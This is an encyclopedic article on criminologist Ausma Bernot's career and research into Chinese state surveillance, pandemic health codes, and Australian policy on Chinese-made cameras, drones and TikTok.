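# Ausma Bernot: career and research on surveillance and Chinese technology governance

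## Who is Ausma Bernot, and how did the career develop?

Ausma Bernot is a criminologist at Griffith University in Queensland, Australia, who studies surveillance and technology governance. She is a lecturer in the School of Criminology and Criminal Justice on the Gold Coast, according to an undated Internet Policy Review profile. In June 2026, Griffith listed her among the school's staff as co-supervisor of two doctoral projects. One compares what predicts online deviance among young people in Eastern and Western societies, and the other examines the use of mediums in police homicide investigations. Her own research started with community projects in China, moved to the Chinese state's use of data and surveillance, and has since turned to facial recognition and Chinese-made cameras, drones and apps in Australia.

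Technology governance means the laws, standards, procurement rules and company practices that determine how people build, buy and use a technology. Bernot takes a socio-technical view, in which a technology's effects depend on the institutions and people around it as well as on its design.

The view matters in practice because the same equipment can be used for very different purposes. In *Navigating Through The Fog* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Contemporary China* that Bernot wrote with Ariane Ollier-Malaterre, Emilie Szwajnoch, Alexander Trauth-Goik, Fan Liang and Ashley Poon, Szwajnoch describes trying to assess a "Safe City" camera project in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan. The city government presented it as a road-safety scheme, and Szwajnoch wanted to know whether the authorities could also use it against protesters. Even the number of cameras bought from China was hard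 to establish, and interviewees reported considerable trouble with cameras that did not work. Szwajnoch concluded that knowing the equipment was Chinese was not enough to answer the question, because Kyrgyz politics, bureaucracy and money would all affect what the network could do.

### Degrees and posts

The fullest account of Bernot's education is a staff profile on the University of Kent's *Governing Scientific Accountability in China* pages. It was last updated on 23 January 2017 and gives her name as Ausma Bernotaite. She was then a research officer in Kent's School of Social Policy, Sociology and Social Research. She had a BA in Contemporary Chinese Studies and an MSc in International Business, both from the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, a Sino-foreign university. She was still studying for a second master's degree, in LGBT Health Policy and Practice, at George Washington University.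 Later profiles omit that degree, so it is unclear whether she finished it.

Kent also listed extensive work in China's life science industry and an interest in forensic science. Several later biographies mention that she worked with forensic science and research organisations around the world, especially in China, but don't name an employer. The period is given as seven years in the contributor notes to a 2021 article that Bernot and Trauth-Goik wrote with Susan Trevaskes, and in Startup Daily's profile of Ausma Bernot, which accompanies a July 2022 article. It is six years in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Dr Ausma Bernot* (2023), dated 5 September, and in an undated profile, online by May 2024, at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Either someone corrected the figure or the two versions count different jobs, so these sources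 only support an estimate of six or seven years.

Bernot did her doctorate at Griffith, in the school where she now teaches. According to an undated profile from the British Educational Research Association, she was a doctoral candidate working on digital surveillance technologies in Asia and on new methods for Chinese criminology. She was also an associate fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British body that accredits university teachers, and was on a team developing digital research training across the university.

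The contributor notes of 2021 describe the project more specifically. Bernot was studying how surveillance technologies and their social context affect each other, and what conditions allow the "totalisation" of surveillance in China (roughly, its extension to the whole of social life). The same wording appeared in The China Story's profile of her, beside a piece she published on 20 November 2022. Her question about conditions reflects the socio-technical view, since it suggests that total surveillance depends on more than having enough cameras and databases.

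She completed her doctorate in 2023, according to an undated FST speaker profile, which fits the "Dr" in the September 2023 profile. None of these biographies names the thesis or its supervisors. Trevaskes was a professor of Chinese Studies at Griffith when she and Bernot wrote together, but that is not evidence that she supervised the thesis.

Bernot's early publications appear under two surnames. *Decentralising Data Collection and Centralising Information in the People's Republic of China* (Trauth-Goik and Bernotaite, 2021) discusses big data in Chinese governance. The article with Trevaskes from the same year uses the name Bernot, as does *Transnational state-corporate symbiosis of public security* (Bernot, 2022), which still dates from the doctoral period and discusses China's exports of surveillance technology.

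By September 2023 Bernot was a postdoctoral researcher at the Australian Graduate School of Policing and Security, part of Charles Sturt University. Bernot's author page at the South China Morning Post lists the same affiliation above two opinion pieces, one from 13 February 2023 on Chinese-made surveillance cameras in Australian government offices and one from 19 May on the Australian military's DJI drones. The appointment may date from the start of that year, though the newspaper could have updated the affiliation after the February piece.

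She then returned to Griffith, where sources give her different job titles. FST introduced her as a Postdoctoral Research Fellow, while The Conversation listed her as Lecturer in Technology and Crime, a post she held by May 2024. The FST profile is undated but must be later than her doctorate, so she probably held a short fellowship before the lectureship, though this is an inference. The lectureship is in "Technology and Crime" in the 2026 journal article and in "Criminology" at Internet Policy Review, but both place her in the same school.

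FST's profile also describes her research around the time of the move. Much of it concerned the flow of data through social media and Chinese-made cameras and drones, as well as the flow of genomic data, a subject close to her earlier work in the life sciences. She was also beginning to study how people across Australia, particularly in marginalised communities, see the harms of facial recognition.

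### Community research in China

Bernot's research began in a student society, before she held any of these posts. She co-founded Diversity, an LGBTQIA+ society at Nottingham Ningbo, in 2014. In a 2025 account of her work in *Navigating Through The Fog*, she described it as still the only formally registered student society of its kind in China. Bernot (2023) recalls in *Double-Speak as LGBTQI+ Resistance* that the society ran workshops, a support group for students, and events for the International Day Against Homophobia, Biphobia and Transphobia. Members travelled to meet other groups in Zhejiang and held joint events with them. As the society grew, they also took up research.

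They used two related methods. In community-based participatory research, members of the community being studied help set the questions and carry out the work. In action research, researchers try to change a situation while investigating it. Both methods suit activists who want to study their own circumstances. But with either one, a research project can also be an activist meeting, which is why the police became interested.

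The first project, in 2016, brought trans activists from across China together in person, for the first time by Bernot's account. Sixth Tone's *After Watershed Year, Chinese Trans Activists Hold First Summit* also called the meeting, held in Ningbo, the country's first national transgender summit, and reported that more than 25 people from a dozen cities attended. One participant, a 21-year-old from a close circle of trans women in Nanjing, had never come across trans men before.

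Much of the discussion was about law and health care. Participants wanted legal protection against hostile schools and discrimination at work, lower requirements for gender-affirming surgery, and an end to official documents that describe being trans as an illness. The organisers worried in particular about mental health, and participants called for research into whether being treated as ill, legally and socially, was making trans people's mental health worse. Bernot, still publishing as Bernotaite, wrote up the conference with Lukas Berredo and H.c. Zhuo in *Transgender Studies Quarterly* in 2018.

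On the evening before the summit, public security officers contacted a volunteer organiser and asked for details. "Do you know anything about that … the transgender event", one of them reportedly mumbled, apparently unsure what he was asking about. Bernot thinks it was probably the first such inquiry for both the officers and the organisers. The organisers moved the event to another location and switched to an encrypted channel. After working in the city for two years without any sign of police monitoring, they had learned that officers were watching them.

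Three legal changes then made it harder for such groups to operate. The Charity Law of 2016 requires organisations that raise funds to register formally, which in practice LGBTQIA+ groups can do only by obscuring what they work on. The 2017 law on overseas NGOs restricted international organisations in China. An official notice in 2021 tightened checks on whether registered organisations were keeping to their declared scope of work.

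Bernot's own research ran into the second of these. In 2018 she and her colleagues were about to launch a follow-up report on trans communities and had posted the English version on Facebook, which China blocks. Public security officers visited the office of their partner organisation, Asia Catalyst, and banned the report's publication or launch in any language. This was a much stronger response than in 2016, when a confused officer asked a volunteer some questions and the summit went ahead.

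Bernot calls this development securitisation, meaning that the state comes to treat research with LGBTQIA+ communities as a security matter, through formal laws and informal pressure. Her account is autoethnographic, so her own experience serves as the data. It is good evidence of what happened to these two projects but much weaker evidence about the country as a whole, since the local police who dealt with one network centred on Ningbo may not have been typical. For the wider claim, she relies on other scholars' work on the repression of Chinese workers, lawyers, journalists and environmental activists, and on a later study with Sara Davies. They interviewed 26 activists from 12 provinces for that study, as they explained in The Conversation's *The Chinese government claims LGBTQ+ people are protected from discrimination*.

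Her co-authors' accounts in *Navigating Through The Fog* suggest that the difficulty reaches well beyond activist groups. Liang describes a survey on attitudes to official policy that needed approval from a university ethics board, the survey firm and a government department. The reviewers objected to three questions touching on trust in the central government, and the team dropped them to get the survey out. Trauth-Goik wanted to interview people in China by video during the pandemic but avoided WeChat, the country's main messaging app, because it filters messages by keyword and scans images and documents. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 and the state secrets law of 2024 have added to the uncertainty because both define their central terms so broadly that researchers can't easily tell what is allowed.

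In her practical advice, Bernot assumes that the police have already assigned someone to watch the group, and she says all communication should ideally go through encrypted channels. Her November 2022 piece for The China Story opens with an example between friends who use WeChat only to signal a move to an encrypted platform. Bernot sends an activist a rainbow emoji on WeChat, and the activist replies that she will be there in a minute. They then talk on the encrypted platform, which the activist reaches through a VPN (a tool for getting around internet blocks).

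According to Bernot, contact with a foreign researcher is itself a danger to activists, because the authorities can accuse them of acting under hostile foreign influence and tighten surveillance on that ground alone. Encryption hides the content of their conversations better than it hides the fact that they are in touch. Most of the consequences she lists stop short of prison. Officers repeatedly invite people to "drink tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, disrupt their leases and jobs, and put pressure on their families. Most of the activists concerned face several of these tactics, and they report more anxiety and other harm to their mental health.

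So the protection has to cover the data too. Researchers should delete what they collect as soon as the project allows and make sure that nobody can identify participants from what remains. Once the interviews are gone, no one else can check the analysis against them, a drawback Bernot does not dwell on. In the article's joint recommendations, the six authors partly compensate for this by asking scholars to report openly, as far as is ethical and feasible, what obstacles they met and how these limited the findings, in an appendix if the journal has no room. They also call for shared training, and for emotional support for researchers who face surveillance themselves.

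Finally, Bernot advises researchers to consider whether they should do a study at all. She warns against extractive research, in which scholars gain publications while participants bear the risk. She wants researchers to weigh the actual benefits before exposing anyone to data collection, and to write down where they stand in relation to the community and how the work could support it. Some projects will fail that test no matter how good the encryption is, and she writes that "there will be cases where it's not appropriate to conduct research."

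## What did Bernot find about surveillance inside China?

Bernot's doctoral project asked what conditions allow surveillance in China to become total. A later profile at The Conversation sounds more sceptical, describing her research as questioning totalisation itself. Her publications from those years suggest that the Chinese state gained much more power over daily life during the COVID-19 pandemic by connecting surveillance systems that had mostly worked separately. The connected system still had large gaps, and those Bernot describes have more to do with coordination, money and training than with the cameras.

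She did much of this work with Susan Trevaskes and Alexander Trauth-Goik. Trevaskes, the professor of Chinese studies at Griffith, had written the first English-language books on criminal courts, the policing of serious crime and death penalty reform in contemporary China, according to the notes to the article the three published in 2021. Trauth-Goik was a doctoral student at the University of Wollongong studying China's social credit systems, a patchwork of schemes that reward or blacklist people and businesses for their conduct. He later became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Vienna.

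### Joining the systems together

Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes (2021) write in *Handling COVID-19 with big data in China* that China already had national surveillance systems before the pandemic, but they were less closely linked, and each served a particular field such as security, industry or government administration. The outbreak gave the authorities a reason to merge them.

The article uses two terms from surveillance studies to describe what followed. A surveillant assemblage is a set of separate surveillance systems joined so that they reveal more together than separately. Function creep is the use of a surveillance system beyond its original purpose. An assemblage makes function creep easier because once data is on a shared platform, agencies that did not help collect it may be able to use it.

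Bernot and Marcella Siqueira Cassiano, then a sociologist at Memorial University of Newfoundland, describe the merger in more detail in *China's COVID-19 pandemic response* (2022). They reviewed all 358 policy documents that the State Council (China's cabinet) and the National Health Commission issued between 2 December 2019 and 29 September 2020, and analysed the 109 that dealt with the outbreak. More than half of the 109 concerned technology. They also used 52 news articles to see how local authorities, mainly in Hubei province, carried out the orders.

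The lowest level was the grid system, which divides neighbourhoods into small areas, each with its own staff. During the pandemic, grid staff linked people's health information to their home addresses so that the authorities could rate each neighbourhood's risk of infection. More than 90% of Wuhan's 1,475 residential communities used an app that let residents report an infection or ask for food and medicine. The level above the grids was Internet Plus, a government programme dating from 2015, which pooled the data on a central platform. A notice of 5 February 2020 required public and private organisations, including all the large technology companies operating in China, to hand over data that could help control the epidemic.

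The health code then used all this data to determine whether each user had to isolate. Users opened it inside Alipay or WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that most people already had. They entered their national ID number, a selfie for identification, their temperature, any symptoms and their recent travel. The system checked this against other records for contact with a confirmed case or time spent in a risky area, and returned a coloured QR code. Green meant the user could go out, yellow or orange meant seven days of isolation at home, and red meant fourteen.

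Guards and volunteers checked the codes at the entrances to housing compounds, stations and most public places, and the scans produced more data. The codes were not strictly compulsory, but life without one was very restricted. In late March 2020, only people with a green code could leave Hubei. By then more than 200 cities had adopted the system.

Users couldn't find out how the algorithm reached its decision. In *China's 'surveillance creep'*, a version of the 2021 article written for The Conversation, Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes report that some people suspected their codes stayed red simply because they came from Hubei. Others saw their code turn red for a single day and never learned why.

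The same piece gives several examples of function creep, some of which were only proposals. In March 2020 a Party member in Guangxi, in southern China, suggested using pandemic surveillance to look for people whom the authorities had previously failed to find. In May 2020 the city government of Hangzhou, where the health codes began, proposed keeping the app after the pandemic to map residents' lifestyle habits, and met a strong public backlash. The social credit systems did change in practice, with new penalties for breaking quarantine or overcharging for medical supplies. In that case an existing system of rewards and punishments took on a health purpose, whereas the two proposals would have extended health surveillance to other purposes.

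Bernot and colleagues' most important claim is that the State Council planned to keep some of the new capabilities and build them into national mass surveillance. They expected this to tighten monitoring of citizens in the long term, but said much would depend on how the public reacted, especially once officials used the systems for purposes unrelated to health. In 2021, most of the evidence suggested that the public supported the QR codes, because they seemed to work and because criticism from Western countries that then introduced their own looked hypocritical.

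The National Health Commission had set up counselling services and telephone hotlines across the country, partly because it thought psychological harm could threaten stability. Bernot and Cassiano also expected these services to last, because they overlapped with a national mental health scheme that the government had been piloting since 2019 and so had a permanent programme to join. The services helped people in distress and gave the state a new source of data about their emotions.

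Bernot and Cassiano write that the merger gave the State Council and the Ministry of Public Security a new ability to correlate people's behaviour in a "totalized way". That is a strong conclusion to draw from policy documents, which are good evidence of what Beijing ordered but much weaker evidence of what the police could do with the data. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that they could not travel to China to interview people, and they leave the system's harms, such as its effects on marginalised groups, to later research.

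Researchers who studied how the system worked in practice found it messier. Using interviews as well as media reports, Liu found that errors, breakdowns and exclusions often disrupted the health code. *When Grid Meets Web* describes a sudden transfer of authority down to urban subdistricts and neighbourhood organisations, on the margins of the formal state. A national platform that relies on thousands of neighbourhood offices gets its data and enforcement from people the central government can't closely supervise.

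Qi Chen of the University of Nottingham goes further in *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance* (2024) and questions how far the state was driving events at all. Chen analysed 9,533 posts on the social media platform Weibo from three key weeks of the pandemic. Property management companies, private guards and homeowners did much to shape the early response. Homeowners wanted outsiders kept out, while tenants and migrant workers needed to get home or to work, and the authorities could present the health code as a way to settle the dispute. People the guards had been turning away had some reason to accept a system that at least claimed to treat everyone alike. This matters a good deal for Bernot's question about conditions because it adds a source of demand for surveillance that a reading of State Council documents is likely to miss.

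### Governance capacity

The pandemic sped up the Chinese Communist Party's existing programme of using data and digital tools to raise "governance capacity" (*zhili nengli*), its term for the state's ability to manage society. "Modernisation of governance capacity" was the main theme of a 2019 meeting of the Party's Central Committee. In *Smart Governance, Smarter Surveillance*, a chapter in the 2021 *China Story Yearbook*, Bernot and Trevaskes argue that this slogan, unlike many of Xi Jinping's others, describes what officials are doing.

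Bernot and Trevaskes argue that public services and surveillance grow together because they use the same platforms, so an app that makes officials quicker and easier to deal with also makes residents easier to monitor. In Daqing, in the north-east, residents can report a broken streetlight to grid staff through an app, and an AI system rates each community's safety partly by how fast the staff respond. A poor rating can hurt an official's chance of promotion. In rural Guizhou, police officers have subsidised video cameras for villagers. Chongqing's police adopted a small program inside WeChat that puts disputing neighbours in touch with a lawyer. In the chapter, Bernot and Trevaskes discuss AI as a component of such systems, including the facial recognition in street cameras, but they do not discuss China's regulation of AI itself.

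Most people encounter the helpful side of these surveillance systems, and the chapter stresses that in many parts of society they like it. For others, the systems are much harsher. The police keep lists of "target populations", which include fugitives, drug users, sex workers and political activists, and can track their movements and messages closely. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, visiting a mosque or planning a journey can set off a police response. During the pandemic, door-to-door health checks also let officers keep track of fugitives and migrant workers. This is a firmer example of function creep than the Guangxi suggestion, because the police were already doing it.

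Bernot and Trevaskes conclude that control is "much less totalising" than comparisons with Orwell or the television series *Black Mirror* imply. Systems in different regions often don't work together, staff lack training, and local governments don't have the resources to do everything the centre asks. In September 2021 the Party's law-and-order commission was still telling local authorities to deal with blind spots and share more information.

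The chapter departs from this view near its end, where Bernot and Trevaskes write that big data makes resistance "difficult if not impossible" and that predictive policing is already good enough to put down any unrest quickly. These claims are hard to reconcile with untrained staff and databases that don't connect. They could both be true if the state can watch a few people very closely but can't watch everyone that way, which fits the chapter's account of target populations. But Bernot and Trevaskes don't say this explicitly, and their stronger claims go beyond what their examples support.

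In a later article, *Surveillance infrastructure in China*, Trevaskes and Bernot (2023) examined the ideas that justify surveillance. They used terms from the promotional material of Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer, and other surveillance firms to explain six concepts in Xi-era ideology. They argue that a camera network needs a definition of risky behaviour, and that in China ideology largely supplies it. When the Party widens its idea of what a well-ordered society requires, companies and neighbourhood groups come under political pressure to watch for more. The promotional material is good evidence of how firms present themselves to official buyers, but not of how well their products work.

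### Where control stops

Bernot's November 2022 essay, *Double-speak as Resistance to LGBTQI+ Repression in China*, draws on her conversations with activists, who are among the people the police watch most closely. She warns that no conversation on WeChat can be presumed private, and security agencies use its data to map the relationships between activist groups. In July 2021 WeChat closed hundreds of student-run LGBTQIA+ accounts overnight. Platforms also freeze individual accounts, or hide a user's posts from everyone except that user.

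Some of her evidence about WeChat comes from *Surveillance State* (2022), a book by the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin. They report that Hu Jia, a civil rights activist, bought a slingshot through WeChat's payment service in 2017 and got a call the next day from a state security agent asking why. Tencent, which owns WeChat, denies giving the police unrestricted access to its data. The story suggests that someone was passing on information about Hu's purchases, but it doesn't show how, or how many users without Hu's record would get such a call.

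Activists respond with what Bernot calls double-speak, a changing set of code words and images. They call an awareness-raising event a gathering of friends. They add a faint rainbow to the background of a poster so that the right people know whom the event is for, and automated censorship has more trouble detecting the rainbow than text. The practice is old. *Tongzhi*, or "comrade", was an official form of address under Mao before gay people adopted it, and censors couldn't easily ban a word that Party members used for each other. In 2001 students at Peking University got permission for a "Tongzhi Cultural Festival" because the Youth League officials who approved it didn't know the second meaning. The university shut it down after a couple of days.

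The festival shows that double-speak can work, though perhaps only briefly. Bernot is more hopeful and writes that resistance inevitably follows control. But she also reports that some groups have left the internet altogether and pass on news only by word of mouth, which gives some reason for doubt. She explains that publishing a dictionary of the codes would give censors a list of words to block. That is a good reason not to publish one, but it leaves readers unable to judge how widely people use the codes or how often the codes fail.

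Bernot reviewed *Surveillance State* for the *British Journal of Criminology* in the same year the essay appeared. She opens the review by saying that the collection of information for monitoring and control is more widespread in China than anywhere else. She traces this to 1978, when economic reform began and the authorities started importing surveillance technology while learning to make their own. But she doubts how much control the collection produces, and the activists' codes are an example of what it can miss even when the police are looking.

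### After zero-COVID

The health codes soon provided a test of the 2021 forecast. In June 2022, after several regional banks in Henan province collapsed, people who had lost their savings began to protest. Chen recounts that the local government gave protesters red codes although they were neither infected nor close contacts of anyone who was. This is a clear case of function creep, and much stronger evidence than anything from Guangxi or Hangzhou, because officials used a health measure to restrict people's movement for a reason unrelated to health.

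The aftermath fits the forecast less well. The case drew national attention, the officials were reprimanded, and the State Council restated that health codes were for pandemic control only. The central government may have objected to the repurposing itself, or only to local officials doing it without permission and getting caught. Either way, Bernot and her co-authors were right that the public's reaction would matter.

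In November 2022, thousands of people protested against pandemic controls, in what Chen describes as China's largest protests since 1989. The government abandoned its zero-COVID policy on 7 December. These events count against the Yearbook chapter's claim that predictive policing could quickly put down any unrest. The state had spent almost three years collecting more data on its citizens' movements than ever before, but it still failed to prevent the protests.

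In March 2023, members of China's legislature and of its main political advisory body openly called on the authorities to scrap the health codes and delete the data. Some local governments agreed. Elsewhere, the fate of the codes and data was unclear, and Chen, writing in 2024, still found a lack of certainty and transparency.

The forecast was right about repurposing, at least in Henan, but its larger claim about what the state would keep is unresolved. A city can retire an app but keep its records, the links between databases, and the more accurate lists of residents that neighbourhood staff compiled. Outsiders would need proof of deletion or an independent audit to know which cities had kept this data. The forecast is also hard to disprove as it stands, because monitoring in China could tighten for many reasons unrelated to the health codes.

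## How does Bernot think democracies should handle Chinese-made technology?

Hikvision, whose promotional material Bernot and Trevaskes studied, and its Chinese rival Dahua both sell cameras in Australia. Bernot accepts that the cameras carry risks and that governments may want to keep them away from sensitive work. But she opposes dealing with Chinese technology through a series of bans on single products, and prefers security and privacy rules that bind every supplier, because insecure or intrusive equipment can come from anywhere.

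### The cameras in government offices

Bernot took her argument to the Australian press during a political dispute in February 2023. In September 2022, James Paterson, the opposition's spokesman on cyber security, had asked the Department of Home Affairs how many Hikvision and Dahua devices federal agencies were using. The department couldn't say, so Paterson asked every agency. The Australian (2023) published the answers on 9 February. Agencies had at least 913 cameras, intercoms, entry systems and video recorders at about 250 sites, including 115 devices at Treasury. Foreign Affairs said it had them at 28 sites but wouldn't say how many.

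Defence Minister Richard Marles ordered his department to remove its cameras. Whinnett (2023) reported in *Purge grows on China-linked CCTV devices* that within two weeks every department had decided to do the same.

Paterson's security argument started with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. A company's promise not to share footage therefore offers little protection if Beijing demands the footage. Hikvision's major shareholder is a state-owned defence contractor, and Dahua's second-largest is the state-owned China Mobile. Paterson conceded that Australians might never know whether the cameras were leaking data. This can be a reason to act, even though it sounds like a weakness in his case, because waiting for proof of a leak makes little sense if the government can't detect one.

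In *Audit*, the media release that accompanied the figures, Paterson (2023) also made a moral argument that doesn't depend on spying. Australian agencies were buying products from both companies, which have supplied the mass surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Later counts helped Paterson's case because they showed that Defence hadn't known which cameras it had, so it couldn't have been managing the risk from them. Defence at first knew of "one system at one site", and Marles soon announced the removal of 42 cameras. By July 2024 the total for Defence was 435, out of at least 1,550 across the federal government, according to *Chinese cameras put our security at risk* (Baxendale, 2024).

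On the other side, Foreign Minister Penny Wong said the cameras were not connected to the internet or to any government data network. SEN, a security trade publication, reported this and added that nobody had found a Chinese-made camera anywhere sending video to the Chinese government. Mike Burgess, the head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, saw "nothing wrong with the technology" but worried about where the data would end up. An offline camera can't easily send footage to Hangzhou, so Wong's point weakens the security case for removing those devices. It doesn't affect the moral case or apply to other cameras in the country. An analyst working for Paterson found 36,709 Hikvision and 10,120 Dahua cameras in Australia that were visible on the open internet.

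### Three different risks

Bernot first responded that February with an article for The Conversation. It describes Paterson's count as a government audit, although it was an opposition senator's tally of what agencies reported. Bernot and Marcus Smith, a specialist in technology law, then examined the cameras at greater length in a peer-reviewed article, *Understanding the risks of China-made CCTV surveillance cameras in Australia* (2023). It discusses three common objections: the manufacturers' links to the Communist Party, their cyber vulnerabilities and their sales in Xinjiang.

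In The Conversation, Bernot notes that Dahua received about US$19.9 million in Chinese government subsidies in 2019 and has its own Communist Party committee, and that Hikvision is an important supplier to the Chinese military. She explains these ties largely in commercial terms. Working with the party-state brings subsidies and a huge domestic market, so companies caught between Beijing's wishes and foreign regulators often choose Beijing. She adds that more Western scrutiny may push them to seek business in countries they see as more stable partners.

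In a commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Bernot and Smith list the Chinese laws that make it hard for a company to refuse a request for data, and they call Australian concerns about data security "warranted". But Bernot says it is hard to prove or disprove that the companies have handed data over.

The second risk is technical. Internet-connected cameras often come with default passwords or software flaws that can let in anyone, including criminals with no interest in Chinese policy. The Australian's report mentions a Dahua flaw, identified by 2019, that could let hackers listen in even when the owner had switched the sound off. In 2022, Russian-language hackers were selling login details for hacked Hikvision cameras.

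Governments can't use technical standards to decide whether to do business with companies that have sold in Xinjiang, because a perfectly secure camera may still come from a company that helped build a system of repression.

Bernot and Smith doubt that a categorical ban on Chinese-made technology is feasible, because the economic cost could be high. They also criticise Paterson's count for recording the number of devices but not their models, data handling or flaws. In The Conversation, Bernot calls the 900 removals "a drop in the ocean" compared with the at least 60,000 Hikvision and Dahua camera networks researchers found in Australia in 2021.

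Their commentary sets out three alternatives. Governments and companies could choose not to use Chinese cameras for sensitive activities, though the two authors warn that this might not remove the risk of espionage. Parliament could strengthen privacy law, especially for biometric data such as faceprints. Regulators could stop organisations from adding surveillance functions without permission. The convenience-store chain 7-Eleven did this when it collected customers' faceprints without their consent.

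The argument about cost is stronger against a national ban than against Canberra's replacement of 1,550 government cameras, which is a modest job and fits the first of Bernot and Smith's own alternatives. Their three alternatives also fail to address the moral objection, since none would stop a government from buying equipment from a company implicated in Xinjiang. A purchasing rule that excluded any supplier complicit in serious abuses would prevent such purchases, and it could apply to companies from every country.

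### Drones, three months later

In May 2023 the Australian Defence Force suspended its use of drones made by DJI, a company in Shenzhen, and began a six-month security audit. Bernot and P. Walsh responded in an article for The Conversation, which the South China Morning Post also ran as *Is China out to spy on Australia with drones and other tech*. The defence force had already suspended DJI drones for two weeks in 2017 and then allowed them only for unclassified, non-sensitive work.

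The article is Bernot's clearest criticism of treating products one at a time. Australia blocked Huawei from its 5G network in 2018, then argued about cameras in February 2023, banned TikTok from government devices in April and grounded drones in May. She calls this a "whack-a-mole" response. An article in The Conversation had already applied the phrase to Australia's treatment of Huawei and Hikvision in 2018.

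Bernot instead wants an in-depth security review of all foreign technology in government use, and a permanent body to vet imports, possibly ASIO's foreign interference task force. Each new product would then go through an established procedure with clear responsibilities, rather than start a new political argument. She also thinks the focus on China distracts from threats from Russia, Iran and non-state groups.

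Bernot supports this partly by noting that there was no concrete evidence of Chinese agencies getting Australians' data through technology companies. Paterson could reply that the lack of evidence means little because a leak would be so hard to detect. Bernot's proposal holds either way, because a proper review would look at how a drone stores and sends data, which is more useful than a count.

### TikTok in four jurisdictions

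Bernot added an international comparison to the argument in *Governing Chinese technologies* (Bernot, Cooney-O'Donoghue and Mann, 2024), an article about TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. The article examined laws, policies and officials' public statements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union.

They use two concepts, technological sovereignty and foreign interference. The first is a state's claim to control the technologies and data its society depends on. The second is covert, deceptive or coercive action by a foreign state to influence another country's affairs, as opposed to open influence such as diplomacy. Interference can threaten sovereignty, for instance if a foreign government secretly gains access to a country's data. But a state can also worry about its sovereignty when nobody is interfering, because foreign companies hold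 so much of its citizens' data.

The worries about TikTok had some basis. In June 2022 BuzzFeed reported that ByteDance staff in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data, citing recordings of 80 internal meetings. ByteDance later admitted that employees had tracked journalists while looking for the source of leaks. When Paterson wrote to TikTok, the company confirmed that staff in China could also access Australians' data.

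The legal responses differed a good deal:

- **United States.** The Trump administration used a committee that reviews foreign investments, and in August 2020 issued an executive order against TikTok under an existing national emergency over the technology supply chain. Courts rejected the order. A ban on federal employees' work devices followed in December 2022.
- **United Kingdom.** Ministers ordered a security review and barred the app from government devices in March 2023. The governing commissions of the two Houses of Parliament barred it from parliamentary devices.
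- **Australia.** In April 2023 the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, issued a mandatory direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's internal security rules. It covered only devices issued by federal departments and agencies.
- **European Union.** The European Commission suspended TikTok on its own staff devices in February 2023. For the public, the EU relied on general laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on any platform with more than 45 million users in the EU.

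Bernot and her co-authors prefer the EU's approach because it is based on people's rights over their data and applies to American as well as Chinese companies. They cite the €1.2 billion fine that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending personal data to the United States. They argue that a policy aimed only at China would miss cases like Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' profiles to influence elections. They acknowledge that the EU has its own interest in weakening American dominance of its digital market.

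All four governments treated TikTok on official phones in much the same way. The European Commission acted before the British or Australian governments, though some members of the European Parliament complained that they were being asked to "trust blindly". Since the rules for official phones were so similar, the EU's advantage lies in the protection it offers everyone else. Dreyfus's direction did not protect Australians who had TikTok on their private phones. They had to rely on the Privacy Act of 1988, which the government was still reforming.

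The article is less persuasive when it describes the American, British and Australian responses as scare campaigns and moral panics with xenophobic overtones. Its case studies mostly recount hearings, reviews and limited device bans, several of which followed the revelations about data access. The article also contains two factual errors. It presents Richard Browne as head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but he headed the Irish body of the same name, so the technical evaluation it credits to the British centre is not evidence about British policy. It also describes the first 19 services under the EU's strictest supervision as all foreign-owned, although they included the German retailer Zalando. Mentioning Zalando would have strengthened the article's argument, because it shows that the EU applied the rules to a European company too.

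*Beyond the Ban*, a later comparison of the EU and the US, found a similar contrast. The EU emphasised regulatory autonomy, public health and democratic integrity, while the US treated TikTok as a security threat and sought to separate its digital infrastructure from China's. But it also found that digital sovereignty becomes more centred on security when governments present it as a defence against foreign interference. In December 2024, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had played a part in interference in Romania's annulled election. Laws that cover every platform can still serve security purposes, and the EU and US approaches may differ less than they appeared to in early 2024.

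### What the camera study found

Paterson's count did not cover the cameras' technical flaws. Bernot later studied these with M. Arif Khan, Khurram Shahzad, Mart Karakaya and Conor Healy, who directs government research at IPVM, an American group that investigates the surveillance industry. Their preprint appeared in February 2025.

In *Cyber Vulnerabilities and Technical Regulation of China-Made CCTV IoT Surveillance Cameras*, Bernot, Khan and colleagues rated the security flaws in a selection of cameras, then reviewed the Australian rules that might apply. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an international method that gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. The score rises if an attacker can exploit the flaw remotely, easily and without a password, and if doing so exposes data or gives control of the device. In recent versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores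 of 9.0 and above are "critical".

Every product had vulnerabilities, but only Hikvision and Dahua cameras had any in the high or critical range. In an article for China Observers, Bernot adds that both brands' cameras are easy to exploit and that the companies are slow to fix reported flaws. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ACSC) issued a critical alert, *Critical vulnerability in certain Hikvision products, IP cameras*, about a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a device, and told users to install an update immediately.

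The policy review found several overlapping sets of cyber security advice, but technical regulation was limited, mostly voluntary and inconsistent. Buyers also had little information to help them compare cameras.

The two brands with the worst ratings are the two that Senator Paterson wanted removed, and the ratings are a good reason for owners to check or replace those cameras first. But they don't show that Chinese ownership caused the flaws. The scores cover only flaws that somebody has found, and researchers and hackers probably search hardest in the best-selling brands. A base score also doesn't account for how a camera is installed, so it would be the same for one of Wong's offline cameras as for one on the open internet.

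If the ratings are right, a strict standard for all cameras would affect Hikvision and Dahua most without naming them. It would also cover any other careless manufacturer, including one from a friendly country. Healy told The Australian in 2024 that the espionage debate tends to "drown out" the wider harm from insecure products. IPVM had found criminals selling footage from hacked Hikvision cameras, including child abuse material, with some feeds priced as low as US$3. A ban limited to government offices would not protect households from this.

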